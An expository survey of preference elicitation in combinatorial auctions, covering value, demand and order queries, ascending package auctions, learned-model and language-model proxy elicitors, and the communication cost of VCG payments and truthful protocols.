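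For the policies that ask about limits, Hudson and Sandholm had to assume how much effort a bidder needs to estimate a value. In their model, a quarter of the full effort gives her either a lower limit of half the true value or an upper limit of one and a half times that value. Full effort, counted as 1 unit, makes one limit exact, so making both limits exact for a bundle takes 2 units. The elicitor asks for the limit expected to narrow the range of values for allocatable bundles the most. Most bundles needed only rough limits. The results hardly changed under a different assumption about effort, but the effort figures in these two rows are not directly comparable with those for exact value queries.

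Restricting questions to allocatable bundles can occasionally increase the number of questions needed. Suppose giving everything to bidder 2 yields 100, and only two other allocations remain. Each gives bidder 1 a different bundle, worth up to 100 to her, and gives bidder 2 the rest, worth 50 to him. If a larger bundle containing both of hers is worth only 40 to her, one question about it would rule out both allocations, since each smaller bundle could be worth at most 40 to her and neither allocation could yield more than 90. But no remaining allocation gives her the larger bundle, so the restricted elicitor has to ask about the smaller ones separately. Hudson and Sandholm prove that such cases at most double the expected number of questions.

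Conen and Sandholm had suggested asking about the bundle that appears in the most remaining allocations, but this policy did worse. Depending on how it broke ties, it asked for either every value or about half of them. Hudson and Sandholm had similar trouble with other policies designed to affect as many allocations as possible. A question can affect many allocations but narrow the range of their possible totals too little to rule any out. The policy for limits avoids this by choosing questions based on how far the limits are likely to move.

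An elicitor that uses only value queries can skip some of them only if it can assume free disposal. Without that assumption, any value it had not asked for could be arbitrarily high, so it would have to ask for every one. Order queries make the elicitor less reliant on free disposal because they can establish that a bidder values one bundle at least as much as another.

*Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Auctions Using Preference Elicitation* (Smith, Sandholm and Simmons, 2002) tested elicitation as a way to divide exploration tasks among robots. The proportion of bids the robots had to evaluate also fell as the problems grew.

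### No fixed plan always saves

An elicitor that uses no randomness cannot save questions in every auction where saving is possible, even with one object and two bidders. Suppose it first asks bidder 1 for her value and she answers 5. It must then ask bidder 2, because he might value the object more. If his value is 0, the elicitor has asked two questions when one would have been enough. If it had asked him first, it could have given the object to bidder 1 immediately, since her value could not be lower than 0. An elicitor that asks bidder 2 first has the same problem when his value is 5 and hers is 0.

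Tossing a coin to decide whom to ask first solves the problem on average, with an expected 1.5 questions in either case. Hudson and Sandholm prove a general version of this result for random value queries. If there are Q values and the shortest certificate needs q of them, the expected number of questions is at most q(Q + 1)/(q + 1), which is less than Q whenever q is less than Q.

The policy provably saves some questions whenever possible, but this guarantee means little in practice. With two bidders and ten items, Q is 2,046. If the shortest certificate had 300 answers, the formula would allow an average of 2,040 questions. In the experiments, this policy asked for nearly all the valuations.

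### Ascending package auctions

An ordinary rising auction elicits preferences too. Parkes (2004), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, gives the example of three bidders who value an object at 10, 8 and 6. If the first two bid the price up to just above 8, the auction ends without the third saying anything. The winner never reveals how much more than 8 she would have paid.

In an *ascending package auction*, the seller quotes prices for whole bundles. Each round works like a demand query put to every bidder. Parkes's own design, iBundle, has the following steps:

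1. Each bidder names all the bundles that give her the largest gain at the current prices, or come within a small amount ε of it. She can win at most one of them.
2. The seller provisionally accepts the combination of bids that raises the most money.
3. If everyone who is still bidding at the current prices has won something, the auction ends. Otherwise, the seller adds ε to the price of each bundle that a losing bidder named, and starts another round.

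In one version of iBundle, each bidder has her own price list. In the example with items a and b, both bidders at first want only the pair, so its price rises for each of them in turn. As the price rises, smaller bundles become as attractive as the pair. The table leaves out differences as small as ε.

| Price of the pair | Bidder 1 bids for | Bidder 2 bids for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | ab | ab |
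| 3 to 4 | ab | ab, b |
| 4 to 5 | ab, a | ab, b |
| 5 to 7 | ab, a, b | ab, b |

When the price of the pair reaches 7, bidder 1 is offering 3 for a and bidder 2 is offering 4 for b. The seller can now earn as much from selling the items separately as from selling the pair, so both bidders win something and the auction ends with the efficient allocation.

The seller has mostly learned differences between values. Bidder 1's bids show that the pair is worth 4 more to her than a and 5 more than b, and bidder 2's show that the pair is worth 3 more to him than b. Bidder 2 never bid for a, even when it was free, so the seller knows only that a is worth at least 7 less to him than the pair. The seller doesn't know the value of the pair to either bidder, only that it is at least 7.

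Parkes shows that, for general valuations, iBundle with personalised prices ends within 3 × min(L, N) × ε of the maximum total value. In the example, steps of 0.1 put the result within 0.6 of the maximum. The second-best allocation is 1 below the maximum, so the auction must end at the efficient allocation. The guarantee holds only if every bidder honestly bids for her favourite bundles at the current prices.

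If all bidders face the same bundle prices, the guarantee also requires that any two bundles a losing bidder names in the same round share an item. Otherwise, she could push up the prices of two non-overlapping bundles while intending to buy only one. Selling both might then raise the most money at the posted prices, but the seller would have no buyer for the second. Auctions with a single price per item are efficient when the items are gross substitutes. Some designs for general valuations, such as RAD, which quotes approximate item prices, performed well in laboratory tests, but Parkes lists no proof that they end at an efficient allocation.

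### Savings and the exponential bound

The experiments are consistent with the exponential lower bound. Hudson and Sandholm cite an early version of it and therefore judge an elicitor by the share of full revelation it avoids. They call the remaining share "vanishing" because it kept falling as they added items. But the amount of information in full revelation grows exponentially with the number of items, so a shrinking share of it can still grow exponentially.

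Suppose, for illustration, that each item after the tenth multiplied the number of questions an elicitor asked by 1.7, while the number needed for full revelation roughly doubled. An elicitor that asked 361 questions for ten items would then ask about 3 billion for forty. That would be less than 0.14% of full revelation, but still more than any bidder could answer. The tests stopped at ten items for value queries and twelve for the rank search, so their results don't show how fast the number actually grows.

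The test valuations were also far from the worst case. The lower bound relies on tied states, where every full allocation has the same total value. In such a state, an elicitor cannot discard an allocation while the upper limit on either bidder's value is even slightly too high. If every added item raises a bundle's value at least slightly, the elicitor has to ask for every value, or 2,046 values for two bidders and ten items. Random draws from a range of ten million will almost never produce a tied state.

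Real valuations could be easier or harder to elicit than these random ones. The test program draws each value from within limits set by earlier values, and the elicitor later uses the same limits to make inferences. Nobody has reason to think that a phone company's values for licences arise this way. A company whose values follow from a few forecasts might have to answer far fewer questions, if the elicitor knew enough about the business to use the pattern. If licences were close substitutes for several companies, many allocations might have nearly the same total value, and ruling them out would take more questions.

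Parkes defends early stopping by arguing that bidders who must report everything at the start always face the worst-case burden, while bidders questioned as the auction proceeds face it only when their valuations require it. However, Hudson and Sandholm's elicitation program stores every allocation separately, and with ten bidders and forty items there would be 10^40 of them. Parkes, citing a 2004 version of their work, wrote that elicitors of this type could handle only a handful of bidders and tens of items. Ascending auctions had already handled problems as large as the software for choosing winning bids could solve, but Parkes knew of no study comparing how much the two approaches require of bidders.

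## Learned models and language-model proxies that choose the questions

Hudson and Sandholm's elicitor infers unknown values only from free disposal and the bidders' own comparisons. If a bidder's first forty answers follow an obvious pattern, the elicitor makes no use of it. Since the late 2010s researchers have used machine learning to exploit such patterns. Their designs share a loop:

1. The seller asks every bidder a few questions.
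2. A program fits a model of each bidder's valuation to her answers. The model gives an estimate for every bundle, including those the seller has not asked about.
3. The program computes the allocation or the prices that would be best if the models were right.
4. The seller asks the bidders about that allocation, or asks what they would buy at those prices. The program refits the models, and the loop returns to step 3.
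5. When the budget of questions runs out, the seller chooses an allocation.

Lahaie and Parkes's procedure has the same structure as the newer designs, but it uses learning algorithms with proven bounds on the number of questions, and it continues until every bidder accepts her offer. The newer designs have no such bounds and usually stop because they have used up their allotted questions.

The usual benchmark is the *combinatorial clock auction*, which governments use to sell radio spectrum. It raised more than $20 billion between 2012 and 2014, according to *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024). The seller posts a price for each item, every bidder names her favourite bundle at those prices, and the price of any item in excess demand rises by a fixed percentage. Once no item is in excess demand, bidders can state values for further bundles they choose. The seller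 then picks the best combination of bids.

Brero, Lubin and Seuken's early design, described in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), used value queries instead of prices. It first asked bidders to value random bundles, then asked each bidder to value the bundle she would receive in the allocation that currently looked best. In simulations it reached higher welfare than the clock auction with only a few questions per bidder. But a phone company may have no business plan for a random set of licences, which makes the opening questions hard to answer. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) returned to demand queries and used the learned models only to choose the prices.

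### Demand queries first, value queries second

Soumalias and colleagues combine demand and value queries, and in their tests each bidder answers 40 demand queries and then 60 value queries. They model each bidder with a neural network built so that adding items to a bundle never lowers its estimated value.

The program uses a value answer to train the network on the difference between its estimate and the bidder's reported value. A demand answer includes no value, so the program finds the bundle with the highest estimated surplus, meaning the network's estimated value minus the posted price. If the bidder chose a different bundle, the error is the estimated surplus of the program's bundle minus that of hers.

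The seller sets the first prices by the clock auction's rule, then chooses later prices at which the models predict that demand will come closest to supply. If the bidders' choices ever match supply exactly, the prices support an efficient allocation and the auction ends. Otherwise the seller turns to value queries about the allocations that look best under the models, skipping any bundle a bidder has already valued.

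A seller who uses only demand queries can miss the best allocation. Suppose three identical licences are for sale, and each of two bidders values one licence at 4.9 and two or three at 10. Whatever the price per licence, a bidder does best by buying at least two or none, so the seller never learns what one licence is worth to either bidder. Only one bidder can get two licences, for a total value of 10, but giving the third to the other bidder would raise the total to 14.9. Blumrosen and Nisan's method for recovering values from demand queries doesn't apply here because it needs a separate price for each item, and identical licences share one price. With 101 licences and bidders who need 51, the same problem can limit the total value to little more than half the maximum. Soumalias and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many auctions in which no number of demand queries guarantees more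 than just over half the maximum, even if bidders also state their values for every bundle they named. In the three-licence example, one value query to each bidder about a single licence solves the problem.

Random value queries have a different weakness, which is that they mostly concern bundles the bidder would never buy. Soumalias and colleagues trained networks on a simulated national phone company's answers and tested them on bundles the company would choose at some prices. The average error was 24% of the average bundle value after 60 random value queries, 13% after 60 demand queries, and 4% after 40 demand queries and 20 value queries.

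Switching from demand queries to value queries can make the result worse. When the seller chooses the final allocation, a bundle that a bidder has named but not valued counts only at the price she was willing to pay. Suppose the best allocation so far is worth 20 but counts for only 10. If value queries then reveal an allocation worth 12, the seller switches to it and welfare falls by 8. To prevent this, the seller uses the first value query to ask each bidder her value for the bundle she would receive if the auction ended at that point. In the largest simulation, omitting this question lowered welfare by 7.3 percentage points, and the auction needed 20 value queries to recover.

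The tests used simulated spectrum sales from a standard suite. The table gives the average share of maximum welfare after 100 queries per bidder.

| Simulated sale | Items | Bidders | Demand, then value queries | Value queries only | Demand queries only, learned prices | Clock auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value grows with the number of items | 18 | 7 | 100.00% | not given | 98.23% | 90.40% |
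| Nearby items are complements | 18 | 6 | 99.96% | 99.61% | 91.64% | 82.56% |
| British mobile spectrum | 29, of 3 kinds | 7 | 100.00% | 99.94% | 99.59% | 99.63% |
| Canadian mobile spectrum | 2 or 3 each of 42 kinds | 10 | 95.19% | 92.23% | 93.06% | 92.47% |

A bidder in the Canadian simulation has more than 10^20 possible bundles, so reaching 95% with 100 questions is a large saving. The first sale has 262,143 non-empty bundles, but it is easier than that number implies because its items affect each other only in pairs. A seller who knew this could determine a bidder's whole valuation from 171 value queries.

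Asking the value queries first lowered efficiency by up to 5 percentage points. In the simulated Canadian auction, the combined method beats learned demand queries alone by 2.1 points, and by 1.5 points when the demand-query method asks more than twice as many questions. Soumalias and colleagues infer that two points are worth over $100 million, since the real Canadian auction of 2014 raised $5.27 billion. That estimate depends on the simulated companies resembling the real ones. Each simulated auction took a week of computing on one processor, which a seller could accept if bidders answered only one or two rounds of questions a day.

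The same combination has worked in a simulated financial market, where investors value whole portfolios of trades. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the combination recovered 88% of the welfare possible with full information, while demand or value queries alone recovered about half. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (Singhal and Mitridati, 2025) used learned prices with demand queries alone for local electricity trading, and its simulated markets cleared in about 15 rounds.

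### Prices chosen for what they reveal

Posting prices that look likely to clear the market sometimes reveals less about bidders than posting other prices would. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) train a program on complete simulated auctions so that it can learn to post a price mainly to help it choose a better one in the next round. They want to reduce the number of rounds because each one takes up bidders' time. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

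The simplest test has one item, two bidders and three possible pairs of values. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values. The baseline is a Bayesian rule that is given the probabilities and picks the price with the best expected result on the next step alone, with partial credit for prices that almost clear the market.

| Bidders' values | Probability | Clearing prices | Rounds under the Bayesian rule | Rounds under the learned policy |
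| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 to 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.35 | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.40 | 5 to 6 | 1 | 2 |

The Bayesian rule opens at 5, which clears the market with probability 0.40. If that fails, neither bidder wants the item at 5 under either remaining pair of values, so the seller cannot tell which pair is correct. The rule tries 3 next, then 1 if needed, and takes 1.85 rounds on average. All five policies that Paul Tosta and colleagues trained open at about 3.5 instead. This clears the market with probability only 0.35, but if it fails, the seller learns the values, which are 2 and 1 if neither bidder wants the item and 6 and 5 if both do. The second price therefore always clears the market, and the average is 1.65 rounds.

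With more possibilities, the gap can be much wider. In a one-item auction with K possible pairs of values, Paul Tosta and colleagues prove that always posting the price most likely to clear can take (K + 2)/3 rounds on average, while repeatedly halving the possibilities takes at most log₂(K + 1), rounded up. For 100 pairs, that is 34 rounds against 7. But the Bayesian rule can avoid this gap. In the three-pair example, a setting that gives more credit for near misses makes it open at 4, and it then also needs 1.65 rounds.

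The larger tests had ten bidders, twelve items and a limit of 50 rounds. The seller knew from the start which one bundle each bidder wanted, so only ten numbers were private. Paul Tosta and colleagues measured how often item prices cleared the market, not the share of welfare reached. The round counts below cover only auctions that every method in the comparison cleared.

| Simulated sale | Cleared by the learned policy | Cleared by the Bayesian rule | Clearable with item prices | Rounds, learned policy | Rounds, Bayesian rule |
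| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary | 68.74% | 71.28% | 72.28% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
| Paths | 95.10% | 95.46% | 97.48% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.23% | 95.54% | 96.22% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.59% | 98.36% | 99.90% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

Both methods took far fewer rounds than adjusting prices in response to excess demand, which took 16 to 30 rounds even with the best step size for each kind of sale. The learned policy needed more rounds than the Bayesian rule in three of the four sales, so its advantage in the one-item example did not carry over. But it chose its prices for a whole auction in 5 to 35 milliseconds, and the Bayesian rule took roughly 300 to 900 times as long. Saving a few seconds of computing hardly matters where people need hours to answer, but it could matter in markets where programs do the bidding.

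These auctions are also far from the cases behind the exponential bound, because single-minded bidders can state their whole valuations briefly.

### Proxies that ask in ordinary language

A language model's training text contains a good deal of information about what the items are, which a neural network trained only on a bidder's answers lacks. The language model can therefore estimate in advance that a digital pencil is worth more to someone who also gets the tablet it works with, and it can use an answer such as "I only want things for travelling" to revise its estimates for many bundles at once.

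*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) puts a language-model *proxy* between each bidder and the seller. The proxy questions the bidder and submits bids for her in Lahaie and Parkes's auction. The baseline proxy used no language model and learned a list of valuable bundles through exact value and demand queries.

Huang and colleagues tried several versions. The first used a language model only to choose the next value or demand query. The second also estimated the value of every bundle the bidder had not been asked about, and cut each estimate by a quarter to avoid overbidding. The third added one open question at the start, which the language model wrote after reading a description of the auction.

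The tests covered three sales of six items each: electronics, jams and chutneys, and scooters and bicycles. Each auction had three bidders, and there were 27 bidders in all. The baseline and the first version both needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% of maximum welfare. The second version needed four, and the third needed two. Most of the saving therefore came from guessing values the bidder had not stated, and the open question improved the guesses.

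The language model gpt-4o-mini simulated all the bidders. It wrote a description of each bidder's tastes, assigned values to all 64 bundles from that description, and answered the proxy's questions. The same model also ran the proxies, so a proxy may guess well partly because it shares the simulated bidder's assumptions about what jam or a scooter is worth. Huang and colleagues found that a Google model gave broadly similar values when given the same descriptions. The values are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but a person with those tastes might still give different ones.

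Guesses alone do not reliably lead to the efficient allocation, so Huang and colleagues also built a proxy that switches to the exact method after ten rounds and shrinks its remaining guesses by 5% each round. It kept the fast start and reached the efficient allocation. However, it needed about ten more exchanges than the baseline to learn a single bidder's valuation exactly, because some of the language model's questions were wasted.

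An auction with six items is small, and a full report takes only 63 numbers. The method would need changes for a large auction because the proxy calls the language model separately for every bundle it has to estimate. With 40 items, that would be about a trillion calls, even though the bidder would not have to report a value for every bundle.

### One description and three hundred answers

A proxy can also answer the questions itself. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to assigning university courses, where students want good combinations but pay no money. In the system it builds on, students enter on a form a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. In earlier laboratory experiments, students made little use of the adjustments and often made mistakes.

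In the new version, the student also writes a free-text description of what she wants. A language model reads it and answers about 300 questions of the form "which of these two schedules would she prefer?" A neural network then learns her preferences from the form and the answers, using a training method that gives less weight to answers that look wrong.

With the proxy, students' schedules were worth on average 19.3% more to them than those they would have received from the form alone. When students instead answered 20 comparisons themselves, without mistakes, the gain was 14.2%. But the proxy left students worse off in 26% of the runs.

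The proxy was right about 72% of the time when the language model was asked to go through the courses, complements and substitutes before choosing. Without those steps, it was right only 60% of the time, and the gain fell to a statistically insignificant 3%.

To see how much accuracy matters, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with simulated answers that were wrong at random.

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the student's schedule |
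| --- | --- |
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

The paper also proves that as long as more than half the answers are right, the student's true valuation minimises the error in training. The last row shows that this gives little protection when there are only a few hundred answers. The real language model, at 72% accuracy, also helped less than answers with random errors at 70% accuracy. One explanation is that it misread the same wish repeatedly, so its mistakes were not random. But the uncertainty around the 19.3% figure is wide enough that chance could account for most of the difference.

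The students were simulated as well. Their form-filling errors matched those of the laboratory subjects, but a language model wrote their descriptions from a list of numerical preferences, and real students may leave out things they take for granted. Soumalias and colleagues also removed all limits on course places, so the experiment measured how well the system learned one student's preferences but did not test competition between students.

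Both proxy studies relied mainly on small language models from 2024. Soumalias and colleagues briefly tried a more capable one, OpenAI's o1, which answered more than 80% of the comparisons correctly, but they stopped because of the cost. Better models should reduce the errors, though no model can infer a wish that the student's description neither mentions nor suggests.

### What prior knowledge replaces

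All these systems need fewer questions because they assume something about valuations before asking any. A neural network's form makes some patterns easier to learn than others, a policy trained on simulated auctions depends on the simulator, and a language model draws on what people usually say about the items. When the real valuations fit these assumptions, a system can use a few answers in place of millions.

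The exponential bound still applies to auctions that use learned models. In the combined demand and value auction with 18 items and seven bidders, naming a bundle takes 18 bits. If stating a value takes 20 bits, all the answers together take fewer than 14,000 bits, but guaranteeing more than half the maximum welfare with 18 items takes at least 48,620. There must therefore be valuations for which the auction achieves at most half the maximum welfare, however good its networks are. Good average results do not rule this out, and under some probability distributions every short procedure does badly even on average.

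The seller may not notice such a case unless the auction ends with a certificate or clearing prices. In the Canadian simulation, the auction with learned demand queries found clearing prices in none of the sales tested. Soumalias and colleagues could report a result of 95% because the simulator contains the true values. A real seller would know what the bidders had reported for his allocation, but not how much better another allocation might have been.

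### Wrong models and mistaken answers

A wrong model does most damage when its guesses help decide the allocation. In the combined auction, the networks choose the questions, but the seller chooses the allocation using only what bidders have reported, so a bad network wastes questions without adding made-up values. In the course system, the final schedule is the one the network rates highest, and Huang and colleagues' proxies bid partly on estimates. In both, a wrong guess can give someone a bundle she does not want.

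Wasted questions can still harm the outcome. In the example of the two phone licences, a network trained on companies that treat licences as substitutes might estimate the pair at 8 for bidder 1, who actually values it at 12. Splitting the licences yields 11, so giving her both looks worse, and a seller with a small budget of value queries might never ask about the pair. A demand query can expose the mistake. At a price of 5.9 per licence, she asks for both, which proves that the pair is worth at least 11.8 to her. Demand queries let the bidder name a bundle that the model undervalues, which is another reason to begin with them.

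Little of this research tests what happens when a method's assumptions come from a different kind of sale than the one it is used in. Soumalias and colleagues tuned the networks in their auction separately for each type of bidder in each simulated sale. Paul Tosta and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of sale and tested it on further sales of the same kind. They describe transfer to other markets as an open question.

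The auction simulations also treat every answer as exact. A real company's estimate of what a set of licences is worth could easily be wrong by more than the two or three percentage points that separate the methods in the Canadian sale. Soumalias and colleagues argue that demand queries are easier to answer early on, because a company can often tell that a licence is not worth its price without knowing what it is worth. They acknowledge there is little scientific evidence on how hard the different kinds of question are to answer. Brero, Lubin and Seuken had shown how to modify their elicitation method so that bidders could report limits instead of exact values, but left a full auction of that kind to later work.

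Language models could in principle simulate bidders' mistakes more realistically than formulas do. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with the results of published laboratory auctions. Three of the models did worse in the same auction formats that people did. For example, their bids were further from the theoretically best bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. But their errors generally differed from people's in size, and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that erred bid too little. Such simulated bidders might help a designer choose between auction formats, but they are a poor guide to how wrong real bidders' answers will be.

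## What is added when bidders may misreport

A bidder can also give wrong answers on purpose. In the example of the two phone licences, bidder 1 values Easton at 4, Weston at 4 and the pair at 12, while bidder 2 values them at 7, 6 and 9. Suppose the seller asks for full reports, gives both licences to bidder 1 and charges her the 12 she reported, which leaves her with no gain. If she had reported 11.5 for the pair, she would still have won, because the next-best allocation yields 11, and she would have gained 0.5. But she doesn't know bidder 2's values when she decides how far to lower her report. If she reports 10, the seller splits the licences and total welfare falls from 12 to 11.

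### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The standard remedy is to charge each bidder the value the others lose because she takes part. Her *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment*, or VCG payment, is the highest total value the other bidders could reach without her, minus the total value they get in the chosen allocation. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would receive both licences, worth 9 to him, but in the chosen allocation he receives nothing. Bidder 1 therefore pays 9 − 0 = 9 and gains 3, while bidder 2 pays 12 − 12 = 0.

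Bidder 1 now has no reason to understate her value. If she reports 11.5, she still wins and still pays 9. If she reports 10, she gets only Weston, pays 9 − 7 = 2, and gains 2 instead of 3. Bidder 2 cannot profit from a lie either. If he claimed the pair was worth 13, he would win it and pay 12 for something worth 9 to him.

The argument works for any number of bidders and items. A bidder's gain is her own value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported value for it, minus the others' best total without her. The first two terms add up to total welfare, and she cannot affect the third. She therefore wants the seller to choose the allocation with the highest total welfare, and an honest report lets him find it.

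### Finding the payments

A seller can know who should win without knowing what the winner should pay. In the earlier partial reports, bidder 2 said only that the pair was worth at most 12 to him and each single licence at most 8. That was enough to give both licences to bidder 1, but her VCG payment could still be anything from 0 to 12.

Nisan and Segal show how to extend any exactly efficient protocol to find the payments as well. After the protocol ends, each bidder states the value of what she received, and the seller pays every bidder the sum of the others' stated values. Each bidder's payoff then equals total welfare, so nobody can gain by misleading the seller. This takes only one more number per bidder, but the seller pays out N − 1 times the total welfare. To recover the money, he charges each bidder a fee equal to the highest total value the others could reach without her. In the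 licence example, the seller pays bidder 2 12 and charges her a fee of 12, while he pays bidder 1 nothing and charges her a fee of 9. Bidder 1 therefore pays 9 on net and bidder 2 pays nothing, which are the VCG payments.

To calculate the fees, the seller runs the protocol N more times, leaving out a different bidder each time. Communication therefore rises by a factor of at most N + 1. The factor is often smaller, because a bidder who wins nothing pays nothing, so the seller needs an extra run only for each winner. With fifty bidders and ten items, at most ten bidders can win, so the seller needs at most ten extra runs.

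Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, show that proving the payments correct amounts to announcing *universal* prices. These support an efficient allocation among all the bidders, and still support one if any single bidder leaves. The price lists from the partial reports are not universal, because bidder 2's price for the pair is 12. If bidder 1 left, bidder 2 would refuse the pair at that price even though he should get it. Prices of 7, 6 and 9 for bidder 2, with 4, 4 and 12 for bidder 1, are universal. Bidder 1's VCG payment is then her price of 12, minus the 3 by which the seller's best revenue would fall without her.

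For a single object, or when each bidder wants one item and there is only one unit of each, Lahaie and Parkes find that proving the payments takes no more real numbers than proving efficiency. With several units of each item, it can take many more. In some of those cases, no method does much better than solving the problem again with each bidder removed in turn. In other cases, the payments require no further answers. For example, in the auction of items a and b, the five answers the elicitor collected before stopping are enough to set the payments at 9 − 6 = 3 for bidder 1 and 8 − 4 = 4 for bidder 2.

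### When the search is inexact

The argument for VCG payments depends on the seller finding the best allocation whenever the reports are honest. If the seller's search can miss that allocation, a bidder may gain by misreporting to change the search's result.

Suppose the seller offers the licences one at a time, gives each to the bidder who reports the higher added value, and applies the VCG formula to the result. If both bidders answer honestly, bidder 2 gets Easton and bidder 1 gets Weston. Bidder 1 pays 9 − 7 = 2 and gains 2. If she instead claims that Easton is worth 8 to her, she wins it and can then truthfully report that Weston adds 8, which beats bidder 2's 6. She pays 9 for the pair and gains 3. In this example, the lie also raises total welfare from 11 to 12.

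But the same lie can backfire. If bidder 2 valued Easton at 7, Weston at 9 and the pair at 16, honest answers would give him both licences. If bidder 1 overstated her value for Easton, she would win it and he would win only Weston. She would pay 16 − 9 = 7 for a licence worth 4 to her, and total welfare would fall from 16 to 13. Her best answer therefore depends on what she believes about bidder 2.

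Nisan and Segal offer a partial solution. Their subsidy scheme makes every bidder want to maximise total welfare, so if the bidders share correct beliefs about the probabilities, the plan of answers that maximises expected welfare is an equilibrium. But the bidders would have to work out that plan and expect each other to follow it.

A safer method is for the seller to fix a short list of allocations in advance and find exactly the best one on the list. The VCG argument then applies again. In the simplest case, the seller offers all the items as one lot, and the winner pays the second-highest value for the full set. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods of this kind give the best known guarantees for truthful protocols that use no randomness. A protocol is *truthful* here if answering honestly is best for each bidder whatever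 valuations the others have, provided the others answer honestly too.

### The communication cost of selfishness

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, asked how many extra bits it takes to make honesty worthwhile, for efficient allocation and for other goals. In their first example, an auction of one object, bidder 1's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and bidder 2's can be anything from 0 to 5. With one-sided revelation, bidder 1 announces her value and bidder 2 names the winner, which takes three bits in total.

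No payments make this protocol truthful. Bidder 1's payment can depend on her announcement only through who wins, since otherwise she would pick the cheapest announcement that gave the same result. So winning must cost her some fixed amount more than losing. If that amount is 2.5 or less, she will overstate a value of 3 as 4 when bidder 2's value is 3.5. If it is more than 2.5, she will understate a value of 2 as 1 when his value is 1.5. Charging her bidder 2's value would make her truthful, but he never reveals it. Fadel and Segal show that no other three-bit protocol works either, but that five bits are enough.

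If bidder 1 knows only the probabilities of bidder 2's values, three bits can be enough. Suppose bidder 2's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, and bidder 1 pays half her announced value if she wins. If her value is 3 and she announces it truthfully, she wins with probability 0.6 and gains 1.5 when she wins, for an average gain of 0.9. Announcing 2 or 4 would lower her average gain to 0.8. Fadel and Segal prove that this approach works for any efficient protocol when the bidders' values are independent. It adds no communication, but setting the payments requires knowing the distribution of values.

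For other goals, relying on beliefs can require much more communication. In Fadel and Segal's example, a manager wants one of k results, and only an expert, who has private preferences among the actions, knows which action produces which result. With an honest expert, the manager names the result and the expert names the action, which takes about 20 bits when k is 1,000. A selfish expert would instead name the action he likes best. He has no reason to lie if he doesn't know which result the manager wants, but then he has to report the result of every action, which takes about 8,500 bits. Fadel and Segal prove that any method that keeps the expert honest needs almost as much communication as this full report. The example assumes that payments cannot depend on whether the action works.

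Fadel and Segal prove that if honesty must be each participant's best choice whatever the others' values are, a goal that honest people can achieve with C bits never needs more than 2^C − 1 bits. Participants can announce at the start what they would say at every point in the conversation, and a C-bit conversation has at most 2^C − 1 such points. Efficient allocation needs far fewer extra bits. If a value takes γ bits to state, the subsidy scheme adds at most Nγ bits for N bidders, or 200 bits for ten bidders with 20-bit values.

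Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008), in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, found the first large overhead under this stricter standard. They studied decisions in which each person either wins or loses and losers pay nothing. For some such decisions, finding both the outcome and the payments takes about N times as many bits as finding the outcome alone. For a single object, the factor is at most three, because the seller can find the winner, repeat the protocol without her to find the runner-up, and ask the runner-up for his value.

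Two people deciding whether to build a bridge can need nearly twice as many bits if they must also compute payments. If they build it, each pays the cost minus the other's value, so the payments reveal both values. Babaioff and colleagues show that with ten-bit values, the decision alone takes at most 11 bits, but for some costs the decision and payments together take at least 19.

Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, then showed that the gap can be exponential. In their construction, one person has a private number, and another has a private table that assigns an outcome to each number. The first person sends her number and the second announces the outcome, which takes about 42 bits with a million outcomes. Her payment has to remove any gain from reporting a lower number, so it depends on the table's entries for all lower numbers. Dobzinski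 and Ron chose her values to make the payment different for every table, so stating it takes at least a million bits.

They also constructed an auction of identical items in which finding the efficient allocation takes few bits and determining the payments takes exponentially more. This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's factor of N + 1 because that factor counts each value as a single number. Fadel and Segal's bound implies that a gap this large can occur only if a value takes an enormous number of bits to state. If bidders care only about their average gain, random payments avoid the problem in many settings. In the example with the table, the seller could pick one lower number at random, ask what it would have led to, and base the payment on that answer.

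### Truthful and sincere guarantees

For large auctions, the more important comparison is between approximate protocols, where the known guarantees differ widely. For 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, the best truthful protocols without randomness secure about 3% of maximum welfare when valuations are submodular, XOS or subadditive, while sincere bidders can secure at least half. For general valuations the figures are about 0.1% and 1%. (With few bidders, selling everything as one lot is better and is also truthful.)

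These figures are for the best known protocols, and better truthful ones may exist. Qiu and colleagues, reviewing the subject in December 2025, list only two results that prove a gap between truthful and sincere protocols, both in restricted settings.

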